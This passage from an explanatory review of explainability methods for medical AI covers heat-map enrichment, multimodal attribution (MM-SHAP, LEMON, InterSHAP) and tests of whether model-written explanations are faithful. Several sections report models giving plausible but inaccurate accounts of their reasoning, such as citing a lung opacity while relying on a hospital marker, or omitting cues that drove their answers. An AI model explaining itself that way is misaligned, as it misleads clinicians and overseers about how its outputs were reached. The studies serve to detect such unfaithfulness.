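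In Hanoi, enrichment (E) made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often than other flags of equal confidence, so the formula counted a high E against a flag. Flags with a high E were more likely to be correct in Hanoi, so the formula adjusted in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same change between the two sites, so it was not specific to Grad-CAM.

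Chapagai and colleagues think the mix of findings explains much of the reversal. In Hanoi, flags for an enlarged heart had a typical E of 1.94, while flags for infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) had only 1.33. If the heart flags at one hospital are mostly right and the infiltration flags mostly wrong, a high E will seem to indicate a correct flag, even if E carries no information within either group. At a hospital where the heart flags are less reliable than the infiltration flags, the same E will seem to indicate an error. When the researchers looked at one finding at a time, enrichment for DenseNet-121 was close to useless at both NIH and Hanoi. The NIH labels may also contribute. Software extracted them from written reports, so some of the "wrong" flags there may have been real findings that the labels missed.

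In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet-121's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half would have reduced this to 42%, and keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced it to 50%. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

### Why the map mostly repeats the score

For DenseNet-121, part of the explanation is arithmetic. The network ends with global average pooling: it averages each of its last grids A^k over all Z cells, multiplies each average by a learned weight w_k, and adds a constant b. This gives the score s, which the network then converts to a probability:

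s = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same equation can start with the cells:

s − b = (1/Z) Σ_ij M_ij, where M_ij = Σ_k w_k A^k_ij

M is the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to show which regions a network uses. The average of its cells equals the score s minus a constant. In such a network, the gradient of s is w_k/Z in every cell of grid k, so Grad-CAM's weight for that grid is also w_k/Z. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map, divided by Z and with negative cells set to zero. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) pointed out this connection when they introduced the method in *Grad-CAM*.

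Take the two grids from the earlier Grad-CAM example, again with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and give them four cells each and a constant of zero:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Second grid | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Class activation map | 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.625 |

The score is 0.5 × 1.75 − 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.625, the same as the average of the map. Swapping the contents of cells 1 and 3 would not change the score, even if one cell lies over the lung and the other over the hospital marker. The map spreads the score over the image and consists of the same numbers, so it can't provide an independent check on how strong the evidence is.

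The map does add the location of the evidence, and enrichment uses only that location. For flags, enrichment and confidence were almost unrelated, so duplicating confidence was not why enrichment failed. Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding. For example, a nipple shadow that the network mistakes for a lung lesion lies over the lung. The transformer has no pooling layer of this kind, so the arithmetic doesn't apply to it, yet its maps were no more useful.

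The study is a preprint, and both network designs are several years old. Of its 303,768 decisions, 86% come from NIH, and the results for DenseNet-121's flags at the new hospitals rest on only 480 flags at Stanford and 1,160 in Hanoi. Enrichment is also a crude summary, because it gives the same value to a map that marks the lesion and one that marks healthy lung on the other side, a difference a radiologist would see at once. Other summaries, such as how much several explanation methods disagree, might work better. No radiologists took part in the study, and a person might get more information from the maps than the formula captures.

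Enrichment did help to find missed findings at the new hospitals when the researchers refitted the formula with labelled films from each site. At Stanford, the gain was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. But it is more useful to reset the model's thresholds with those films, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend. With the threshold set at NIH, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but less than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked most films with edema above those without. A heat map that appears only beside a flag would not have helped the Stanford patients with edema, because the model almost never flagged them.

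## How are decisions based on several kinds of data explained?

A heat map on a chest X-ray marks a spot but doesn't show the radiologist what the network detected there. A written explanation beside the map could help. Many medical models also use the patient's notes or vital signs, which the heat map doesn't cover. Researchers call explanations for both problems multi-modal, but the problems need different solutions.

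### Writing a reason and pointing to the evidence

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) presented their system as the first that could both justify an answer in words and point to the evidence in the image. To collect human explanations, they asked annotators to complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because.." for 18,030 photographs of people doing things such as mowing a lawn, with the correct activity already filled in. They also gathered 41,817 written reasons for answers to questions about a second collection of photographs. For some images, annotators outlined the parts that best justified the correct answer.

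For a question about a photograph, the system works in these steps:

1. An answering network takes the photograph and the question and picks one of 3,000 possible answers.
2. An explanation network takes the photograph, the question and that answer, and computes a weight for each cell of a 14 by 14 grid over the image. These weights are the map that the user sees.
3. The explanation network averages the image features using these weights, combines the result with the question and the answer, and generates a reason one word at a time.

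During training, the penalty for the explanation depends on how well the generated words match the human reason, not on whether they agree with what the answering network used. Park and colleagues kept the human outlines for testing, so the explanation network learned whichever weights helped predict the next word. The people who wrote the reasons had been given the correct answer and knew nothing about the model. Rodis and colleagues add that such reasons reflect each writer's background and temperament and sometimes contradict each other.

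The test results show how far the two networks can diverge. Park and colleagues ranked the grid cells of each map and correlated the ranking with the human outlines:

| Map | Questions | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Answering network's own weights | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Explanation network's weights | 0.34 | 0.39 |

They take this as evidence that learning to write reasons also improves pointing. The maps do become more plausible, but for activities they can't simply be copies of the answering network's own map, which had almost nothing in common with the regions people outlined. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the model need not attend to the same evidence when it decides and when it justifies the decision.

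A written reason and a visual map can each explain what the other leaves unclear. When asked whether a surfer was leaning forward, the system answered correctly but gave the reason "because he is riding a wave", while its map showed the evidence more clearly. When the question was whether the sky was cloudy, the map highlighted a few patches of sky, which did not explain the answer, but the written reason was that the sky was clear blue.

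Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the system had answered correctly. The participants saw the image, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer. For questions, they guessed right 57.5% of the time without an explanation and 70.0% with one. For activities, the figures were 51.5% and 80.5%. Much of this gain may come from the explanation revealing the system's answer. If the correct activity is mowing a lawn and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, participants can tell that the system answered "vacuuming". A radiologist could not use an explanation this way, because she has the software's answer but doesn't know the correct one.

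### How current models mark a region

A vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images, doesn't need a separate explanation network. In *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026), the model marks part of the image by writing the corners of a box as four numbers in the middle of its text. The software feeds that part of the image back into the model, which then continues the text. Training treats the coordinates like any other words.

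Training a model to draw these boxes requires examples that include them. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) started from written reasoning that had led to correct answers, extracted the objects it mentioned, and used image-segmentation software to find them. A further round of training rewarded the model for correct answers and for boxes around the right objects. On spatial questions, the resulting model matched one from the same family with almost seven times as many parameters, so marking regions can improve the answers as well as what the user sees.

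Other developers also create training examples by starting from the correct answer. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) gave a commercial model the image, the question and the correct answer, and told it to box only what was needed to verify that answer. *PatchCue* (2026) gave a model visual cues and the correct answer, and had it write the reasoning that connects them. Like those of Park and colleagues, these training examples justify an answer already known to be right. Experiments are needed to show whether models trained on such examples give the actual reasons for their answers.

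Some systems add the image region after they have produced the answer, so the region can't affect it. In *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), a model judges whether an image supports a claim and writes a justification. Another language model then picks a phrase from the justification, and an object detector draws a box around what the phrase describes. If the invented pneumonia model wrote "opacity in the left lung", such a detector would box the opacity, even though the output depended on the hospital marker.

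The reverse order gives a firmer guarantee. In one task from *SciEGQA* (2025), a collection of questions about scientific documents, a model marks the relevant region of a page. The software passes only that region to a second model, which therefore can't use anything else on the page to answer the question. As in Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review example, though, the reader still doesn't learn why the first model chose that region.

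### Putting every input on one scale

When a model takes several inputs, explaining each one separately can hide which of them it relied on. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* gives the example of a model that reports pneumonia from a chest film and a clinical note. One method highlights the lungs on the film, and another highlights "common cold" and "fatigue" in the note. A clinician would conclude that both inputs supported the diagnosis, but the model relied on the note and ignored the film. This can easily happen because software usually colours the strongest region of a map red, however small its effect on the output.

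Many researchers use attention weights instead, which control how a network mixes information from different parts of its inputs. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research published between January 2020 and early 2024 and found that this was the most common way to explain multi-modal models built on attention. This method often missed interactions between the inputs. A region can also have a large attention weight even when masking it doesn't change the output.

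A more direct approach scores words and image patches together, in units of the model's output. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, compute a Shapley value φ for every word and every patch. They then add up the absolute values for each modality:

text share = Σ_text |φ| / (Σ_text |φ| + Σ_image |φ|)

Suppose two words in a note have values of 0.30 and −0.10, and two patches of the film have values of 0.05 each. The absolute values add up to 0.40 for the text and 0.10 for the image, so the text share is 80%. A clinician who saw this percentage beside the two maps would know that the film had little influence on the decision.

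Earlier researchers measured a modality's importance by removing it and seeing how much accuracy fell. Parcalabescu and Frank give two reasons why this can mislead. If a model misreads an image and answers wrongly, it will probably also be wrong without the image, so the image seems not to matter. And when the task is to decide whether a caption fits a picture, a model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat under a photograph of a dog will also reject it without the photograph, so accuracy again doesn't fall.

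In a test of six models on matching captions to photographs, the text share with correct captions was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP and between 57% and 64% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or on images, and these results suggest that the balance varies from model to model. It also varies with the input, as LXMERT's text share rose to 62.8% when the captions didn't fit. An average over a test set is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on text for a single patient.

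MM-SHAP needs many runs of the model for each explanation. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, try to get a similar result more cheaply by extending LIME. Their software divides every input into units, such as image regions, words or fields in a table. It masks random selections of units across all the modalities at once, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a single linear formula by minimising

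(1/2N) Σ_i π_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ_m τ_m √(Σ_{j in m} β_j²) + λρ Σ_j |β_j|

Here y_i is the model's output for copy i, and z_ij is 1 if that copy still contains unit j and 0 if not. The first term, with its weights π_i, comes from LIME. The middle term gives the method its grouped sparsity. It penalizes each modality m unless all of that modality's coefficients are zero, so a modality that contributes little tends to drop out. The last term does the same for single units. λ sets the overall strength of the two penalties, ρ sets the balance between them, and τ_m corrects for differences between modalities, such as their number of units.

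Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with MM-SHAP and with DIME, an older extension of LIME that separates the contributions of single modalities from their interactions. The task was answering questions about photographs. They scored faithfulness with a deletion test, arranged so that a higher number means a steeper fall in the output:

| Model explained | Method | Deletion score | Runs of the model | Seconds |
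|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.28 | 181,000 | 61 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.76 | 96,000 | 10 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.10 | 2,700 | 8 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.41 | 264,000 | 43 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.99 | 104,000 | 31 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.37 | 5,100 | 21 |

LEMON came close to DIME's faithfulness with far fewer runs. For CLIP, the differences in faithfulness were small compared with the variation between questions, which had a standard deviation above 2.5 for every method. The headline figure of 35 to 67 times fewer runs applies to CLIP, and the figure for LXMERT was 20 to 51 times. The reduction in time was smaller, as LEMON was only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as MM-SHAP. LEMON's rankings also vary between repeated runs.

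The researchers then applied LEMON to a model that detects abnormalities from a chest X-ray, clinical text and vital signs. The X-ray received an average of 68% of the weight, the text 26% and the vital signs 6%. In 23 of 24 cases, at least one of the eight highest-ranked image regions had a tenth or more of its area inside an ellipse that a radiologist drew around the finding. This lenient criterion measures plausibility. A more useful result came from a single case in which the model gave a 97.7% probability of edema. LEMON assigned most of the weight to the text, especially the word "edema", which was already in the notes. This would show a doctor who wanted an independent reading of the X-ray that the model had probably not provided one.

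### Inputs that matter only together

A common scale is still not enough when two inputs have an effect only in combination. Imagine a program that checks radiology reports. It outputs 1, an alarm, if the film and the report disagree about pneumonia, and 0 if they agree. All four combinations of film and report are equally likely. For comparison, another program outputs 1 if both show pneumonia, 0.5 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The table gives each program's expected output as more of the input becomes known, for one case each:

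| What is known | Alarm, film and report disagree | Averaging program, both show pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The film | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The report | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Neither the film nor the report explains any of the alarm on its own. A film that shows pneumonia is as likely to come with a report that matches it as with one that doesn't, and the same is true in reverse. Explaining each modality separately therefore attributes 0 to the film and 0 to the report, even though the output rose by 0.5.

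Shapley values do account for the rise. The film adds 0 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.25. The report's value is also 0.25. But the averaging program gets 0.25 for each too, so the Shapley values again don't show whether there is a joint effect, as with the cough and the fever. MM-SHAP would give a 50% text share for both programs. LEMON's formula has no term for combinations either. Fitted to the four rows of the alarm column with equal weights and no penalties, it gives the film and the report a coefficient of 0.25 each.

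The difference shows up in the interaction, which is what the two inputs add together beyond what each adds alone:

interaction = s(both) − s(film) − s(report) + s(nothing)

For the alarm, this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is the entire rise. For the averaging program, it is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.

*MultiSHAP* (2025) computes the interaction between each image patch and each word. A positive value means that the two reinforce each other, and a negative value means that they suppress each other's effect. For the alarm, these values could link the opacity on the film to the words "lungs clear" in the report.

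InterSHAP expresses interactions as a single percentage for a whole model. According to *MSCR* (2026), it subtracts the interactions from each modality's Shapley value to get that modality's own effect, then calculates what share of the total comes from interactions. The alarm scores 100%, because subtracting half of the interaction from each modality's Shapley value of 0.25 leaves nothing. The averaging program scores 0%.

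Real models score much closer to the averaging program. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, examined four network designs that predict how long brain tumour patients will survive, using microscope slides and gene activity from 575 patients. On artificial data with the same structure as the alarm, the measure gave 99.7%, so it can detect interactions. On the real data it gave between 3.0% and 4.8%, even though one design multiplies the two inputs together. The design with the least interaction ranked patients by survival far better than the one with the most. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports similarly low figures for MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, where a training method meant to encourage interactions raised the share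 from 1.34% to only 2.54%.

These results weaken the case against explaining modalities separately. Swift and colleagues point out that if a model nearly adds up the separate contributions of its inputs, an explanation of each input remains valid on its own, as long as the explanations share a common scale. But the low shares attributed to interactions may have other causes. The networks that processed the slides and the genes had been trained separately, which may have removed interactions before the measurement. Models may also fail to learn interactions that exist in medicine. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) found that information available only from the combination of inputs was the hardest kind for existing models to capture. The share also varied greatly between patients, so a low average doesn't rule out a large interaction for an individual patient.

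The measurement also depends on how the software masks an input. Swift and colleagues usually replaced a missing input with the average over all patients. When they used zeros instead, the interaction share for one design rose from 3.0% to 12.1%, because the zeros gave the network inputs unlike any in its training data. MM-SHAP also uses zeros to mask image patches.

### What a multi-modal explanation should have to pass

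*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* proposes criteria that any explanation of a multi-modal model should meet, whatever method produced it. One of them links the explanation to the effect of removing a whole modality. Write f(x) for the model's output, E_m(x) for the part of the explanation about modality m, and x₋ₘ for the input with that modality replaced by something neutral, such as a blank image:

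Δf_m = |f(x) − f(x₋ₘ)|

ΔE_m = ‖E_m(x) − E_m(x₋ₘ)‖

ΔE_m ≥ α_m × Δf_m − β_m

If removing a modality changes the output, the explanation of that modality must change by at least α_m times that amount, minus a tolerance β_m. The same constants α_m (above zero) and β_m (zero or more) must work for every input. With α_m = 1 and β_m = 0.1, for example, if blanking the film lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia by 0.6, the heat map must change by at least 0.5. A heat map that was nearly empty to begin with fails, because it did not show the model's dependence on the film.

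The paper claims that this rule also prevents an explanation from overstating a modality's role, but the inequality sets only a lower limit. In the paper's example of the model that ignores the film, blanking the film doesn't change the output, so Δf_m is 0 and any heat map passes, including the misleading one over the lungs. Ruling out that heat map would also require an upper limit. Every explanation also passes if the model's output is a probability and β_m is set equal to α_m.

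Another criterion applies the sufficiency and necessity tests to one modality at a time, leaving the others intact, and requires the explanation to pass both tests for every modality. The alarm example shows why it helps to start from the complete input. Masking either the opacity or the words "lungs clear" lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.5, so both count as necessary, although neither explains anything alone.

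Testing one modality at a time has the same problem as the deletion test on molecules with two sufficient patterns. If the film and the note both indicate pneumonia and either is enough for the model, removing the evidence from only one leaves the output unchanged. An explanation that correctly identifies both then fails the necessity test twice, and the model's dependence on them shows only when both are removed at once. If the model doesn't use the film, a correct explanation also fails, because it highlights nothing on the film whose removal could change the output.

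This position paper illustrates its criteria with a few examples but doesn't test existing methods systematically. It calls for benchmarks built from artificial tasks in which the contribution of each modality is known, and the disagreement alarm could be one such task. For a model already in use, a developer can remove whole modalities in every combination and record the outputs. With a film, a note and vital signs, that takes eight runs per patient.

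## Are multi-modal explanations accurate?

Suppose the pneumonia model that relies on the hospital marker also writes a reason for its output. For the film with both the marker and an opacity, it writes "there is an opacity in the left lung", and a heat map highlights the opacity. The text and the map agree, and the radiologist can see the opacity on the film. But the output depends mainly on the marker, so both explanations are mostly unfaithful in the same way.

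The usual way of training models to write reasons makes inaccurate explanations likely. The model learns to imitate human reasons, as in Park and colleagues' system, and people who explain a pneumonia film mention opacities, never markers. If a model relied on a marker in the film, training would penalize it more for saying so than for citing opacities. If developers also train the map on regions that people outlined, or if the software draws a box around whatever the text mentions, the map will agree with the text, so their agreement isn't evidence of how the model reached its diagnosis.

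*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) points out that a model can learn which phrasings of a question nearly always have the answer "yes" in a collection of chest X-rays, and then answer correctly without finding anything in the image. If the model has learned to write reasons from human examples, it will probably still describe a finding.

### Scoring the text alone

Gautam, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, analysed nine systems from MediaEval Medico 2025, a competition in which teams built models to answer questions about endoscopy images of the digestive tract. A second task asked for explanations of the answers. A language model scored these from 0 to 1 on five scales, four of which appear here for the top four teams:

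| Team | Correctness | Faithfulness | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Nepal | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| CVG-IBA | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| SSN-InnovateX | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| IReL@IIT(BHU) | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.25 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that better answers did not consistently come with faithful and complete reasoning, but in this table correctness and faithfulness mostly rise and fall together. The table shows a clearer gap between clarity and faithfulness. IReL's explanations were as clear as CVG-IBA's but scored about half as high on faithfulness. On questions about whether a finding was present, the scores were 0.66 for clarity and 0.06 for faithfulness.

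Systems that followed a fixed reasoning structure or marked regions of the image seemed more reliable. Gautam and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, because the teams' systems differed in many ways and nobody removed one component at a time to measure its effect.

"Faithfulness" here is also only the scoring model's rating of the text. Team Nepal's system answers the question, then asks its model further questions, such as the finding's location and colour, and a language model turns the replies into an explanation. The explanation may describe the image well, but the score can't show whether the original answer depended on any of those details. The organisers planned to have experts rate the explanations but did not do so at scale.

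### Asking what a missing input would change

A better test compares a model's description of its own behaviour with what it does. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) give a model one of two inputs and ask for three things: its answer, the answer it would give if it also had the other input, and whether the input it has is enough to settle the question. They then supply the missing input and record the new answer. For example, a model might read a film's plot summary, classify the film as a drama, and predict that seeing the poster wouldn't change its answer. If it answers "drama, horror" once it has the poster, the prediction was wrong. The prediction and the new answer have the same form, so nobody has to interpret a free-form explanation or decide which pixels to cover.

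They tested ten vision-language models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, and eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One task was to name the genres of 300 films from the summary and the poster. Two others were mathematical, and each problem came both as text and as a picture with the same information. The last consisted of 55 questions about driving scenes, with six camera views split into two sets of three. Withholding each input in turn gave 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. These are the medians for each task:

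| Task | Model predicts that its answer would change | Answer actually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics: symmetry of a function | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Mathematics: maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations, answers changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. When a model warned that its input was not enough, it was usually right. For films, the median rate at which answers changed after such a warning was 77.6%. But only 13.9% of the film answers that changed had come with this warning. A radiologist should therefore take such a warning seriously but not treat its absence as reassurance.

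The film result depends partly on strict scoring, because one added genre counts as a change. Counting largely overlapping answers as unchanged lowered the rate of change only to 62.9%. The prompt mattered more. It included a sentence allowing models to repeat the current answer if the missing input would add nothing. Without that sentence, two models predicted changes for 32.0% of films instead of 10.3%. In tests of four alternative wordings on these two models, actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 combinations.

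Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what answer each input would have supported on its own. For films, the models claimed that neither input was enough alone in 14.3% of cases, but this was true in 38.0%.

The driving questions came with human annotations of which camera view showed the answer. When a model's explanation singled out one set of cameras, that set matched the annotation 97.3% of the time. When the researchers inferred from the model's answers which set it had needed, the inferred set matched 86.9% of the time. One would expect this gap if the models had learned to give plausible reasons, but with only 55 questions, the evidence is suggestive at best.

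None of these tasks is medical. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, although two small ones made the same errors with it switched on.

### Reports on patients with missing tests

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) applies this approach to a model that estimates the probability that a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The model uses demographic data, cognitive tests, an MRI scan, a PET scan for the protein amyloid, a spinal fluid test and a genetic test. Clinics often lack some of the last four because they are expensive or invasive. Kamalov took the complete records of 307 research participants, 91 of whom had developed dementia within 36 months, and hid every combination of these four inputs. He recorded each prediction and its Shapley values, then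 restored the hidden data to see what they would have changed.

Missing data can make the attributions misleading before anyone writes a report. If the PET scan is missing, most methods put a substitute in its place, such as the average over other patients, and the attribution method scores the substitute like any other input. Even when the software leaves the scan out entirely, its absence can shift the prediction and earn a score. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and measures its share of the total:

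phantom share = Σ_missing |φ| / Σ_all |φ|

If the missing scan gets a value of 0.06 and the absolute values for the available data add up to 0.24, the phantom share is 0.06 out of 0.30, or 20%. The average phantom share ranged from 11.7% to 22.6% across five common ways of handling missing data, and was lowest when the model received a flag for each missing test. When all four tests were missing, the average was between 28% and 45%.

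These scores may be faithful, because a substituted value or the absence of a value can affect the output. They become misleading when a doctor reads them as evidence about the patient. The phantom share also depends on the reference with which the method compares the patient. If the software fills in missing values with averages and the reference is the average patient, the phantom share is zero because the substituted and reference values are identical.

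Four language models then turned the predictions and attributions into reports of up to 200 words for doctors in a memory clinic. Three were open-weight models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model wrote reports on 40 participants, covering every pattern of missing data, five ways of handling the missing data and four prompts, for a total of 51,200 reports. The basic prompt listed the available data but did not mention that any were missing. The second named the missing tests, and the third required a fixed template. The fourth added an automatic check to the template, and the model had up to three rounds to revise any claims that failed.

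To check the reports, another language model split them into individual claims. A report might say, for example, "The amyloid scan raises this patient's risk, and a spinal fluid test is unlikely to change the assessment." The first claim is wrong if the scan was missing or its attribution was negative. The second is wrong if restoring the hidden test result moves the predicted probability by 0.10 or more.

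| Prompt | Open-weight models: missing tests acknowledged | Open-weight models: correct claims about adding a test | Sonnet 5.5: missing tests acknowledged | Sonnet 5.5: correct claims about adding a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 47.9% | 38.7% | 90.0% | 16.8% |
| Names the missing tests | 88.1% | 26.8% | 88.2% | 6.3% |
| Template | 84.8% | 40.5% | 94.5% | 81.5% |
| Template with checking | 83.6% | 69.4% | 95.2% | 99.9% |

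Naming the missing tests in the prompt led the open-weight models to acknowledge most of them and cut the share of their claims that cited a missing test as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%. It did not improve their claims about which test to order next, which a doctor might well act on. Across all prompts, the open-weight models said in 71% of these claims that a missing test would change the assessment, but it would have done so in only 26%. Sonnet 5.5 mostly claimed the opposite. Neither the open-weight models nor Sonnet 5.5 had any basis for these claims, since the prompt did not indicate how the missing result would affect the prediction.

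Checking the claims helped most, but a clinic could not copy the procedure directly because the checker used the hidden test result, which doesn't exist yet for a real patient. A clinic could instead run the model on hypothetical results, such as a positive and a negative amyloid scan, and report both predictions. The open-weight models' 69.4% is also lower than the score from always claiming that a missing test would change nothing, which would have been right about 74% of the time over all four prompts.

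The automatic check also missed most claims that gave the wrong direction, such as saying that a test result raised the risk when its attribution was negative. A language model annotated 50 reports in detail, and a memory clinic physician confirmed all the annotations. Of these reports, 27 contained a wrong direction or a wrong fact about the patient, and the check had flagged none of them. The check often failed to recognise claims about direction, which reports can express through headings and lists.

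Kamalov therefore had language models judge a sample of 1,626 reports. Between 86% and 88% of the open-weight models' claims about direction were correct under every prompt, so the checking had not improved them. A report contains several such claims, and under the basic prompt 57% of the open-weight models' reports had at least one wrong direction. With the template, accuracy was 73.8% for the smallest model and 92.0% for the largest open-weight one, and the judges found no errors in the sampled reports from Sonnet 5.5. One of the judging models had drafted the annotations that Kamalov used to validate the judging, so these figures need independent confirmation.

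Phantom attributions carried over into the text. According to Kamalov, the odds that a claim cited a missing test as evidence doubled when the phantom share went from 0% to 100%. An increase of ten percentage points, which is closer to the differences between methods, raises the odds by about 7%.

The open-weight models also wrongly described data as missing in about 3% of their reports on patients with complete data. This never happened with the template, which has a field for missing tests that the model can fill with "none".

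### Covering the evidence on a film

A vision-language model that reads the film itself can point to its evidence, and researchers can test this by changing the film. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, started from films on which experts had drawn boxes around the findings. They asked six models whether there was evidence of a given finding and kept a case only if it met three conditions:

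1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when image-editing software removed the finding from the box.
3. The answer stayed the same when the software edited the rest of the film.

In the remaining 3,940 cases, the researchers had good reason to believe that the model's answer depended on the contents of the box. They measured each explanation's overlap with the box by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. When the models were asked to point to their evidence, the average overlap was only 2% to 8% for direct answers, depending on the collection of films. Some of the other existing methods did better, but the one with the highest overlap on one collection, at 39%, highlighted so much of each film that it was almost certain to include the box.

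Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, covers up named parts of the anatomy, such as the left lung or the heart, and reports the part whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's original output. Its average overlap was 38%, against about 26% for the best of three existing methods that the researchers had tuned on separate films. The test somewhat favours MedFocus, because both the test's case selection and MedFocus rely on changing regions of the film. Still, a method that measures a region's effect has a more direct claim to being faithful than one that asks the model to name the region.

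The results also cover only the small share of questions that met all three conditions, which was 2.3% for one general model and 4.9% for a version of it with medical training. On the other questions, the model answered wrongly or the edits did not confirm that it had relied on the finding in the box.

Attention maps also did badly in *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which covered each patch of a film in turn and compared the effect on the model's answer with the attention map. For several versions of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, the correlation was between −0.17 and −0.05, so the highlighted patches tended to matter slightly less than the others. On a second collection of films, it was about +0.06. The maps therefore contained almost no information about which patches mattered. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the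 same answer without the film 99.1% of the time, so the film had little influence for a map to explain.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used two ordinary X-ray classifiers as a control, and their heat maps overlapped with radiologists' outlines more than chance would predict. But they report the patch-by-patch correlation only for the vision-language models, so it isn't clear how well a good map would score on that measure.

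### Editing the written reasoning

Many language models write step-by-step reasoning before they answer. The model processes this text as it continues, so the reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a reason added afterwards. But it can still omit factors that influenced the answer. Javadov and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and a team at Anthropic (2025), which found that models can fail to mention cues that demonstrably drove their answers. They also cite a more positive result from Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour on related inputs. The latest models' written reasoning needs the same kinds of test, because long or fluent reasoning is not necessarily faithful.

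*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta et al., 2026) tested two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions about X-rays and other scans. Each model wrote out its reasoning, then another language model changed one clinical detail in it and worked out which answer the edited text implied. For example, if the question is whether there is an opacity in the right lung, changing "right" to "left" in the reasoning should change the answer from yes to no.

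When the researchers presented the edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med gave the answer it implied in 33.3% of cases and MedGemma in 55.9%. When they replaced the model's own reasoning with the edited text and let the model continue, the figures rose to 73.5% and 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers under the same conditions. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer.

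The average combines kinds of edit that the models followed at very different rates. When the edited text replaced their own reasoning, the models followed changes to whether a finding was present in 86.0% and 74.3% of cases, but changes to which side it was on in only 17.2% and 47.4%. The figures for side come from just 29 and 38 cases, but an error of this kind could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

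Even a model that always followed the edited text could give an unfaithful account of the image. The pneumonia model could detect the hospital marker, write "opacity in the left lung" because of it, and then base its answer on that sentence. Changing the sentence to "no opacity" would change the answer, so the model would pass the test. A tester would have to remove the marker from the film and have the model write its reasoning again to see the marker's effect.

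## How stable are explanations?

A tester who has the pneumonia model explain the same film twice may read about an opacity the first time and an enlarged heart the second, although the probability hardly moves. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the output stays nearly the same. The output can stay nearly the same through four kinds of change:

- The input changes slightly, for example because the X-ray is a little noisier.
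- The explanation method runs again on the same model and input, with new random samples.
- The developer retrains the model and gets different parameters but equal accuracy.
- In a multi-modal model, someone rewords the clinical note, or one of the inputs is missing.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. If a barely different image of the same tumour would highlight a different region, the map is a poor guide for the biopsy, even if the diagnosis is right both times.

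### Measuring how far an explanation moves

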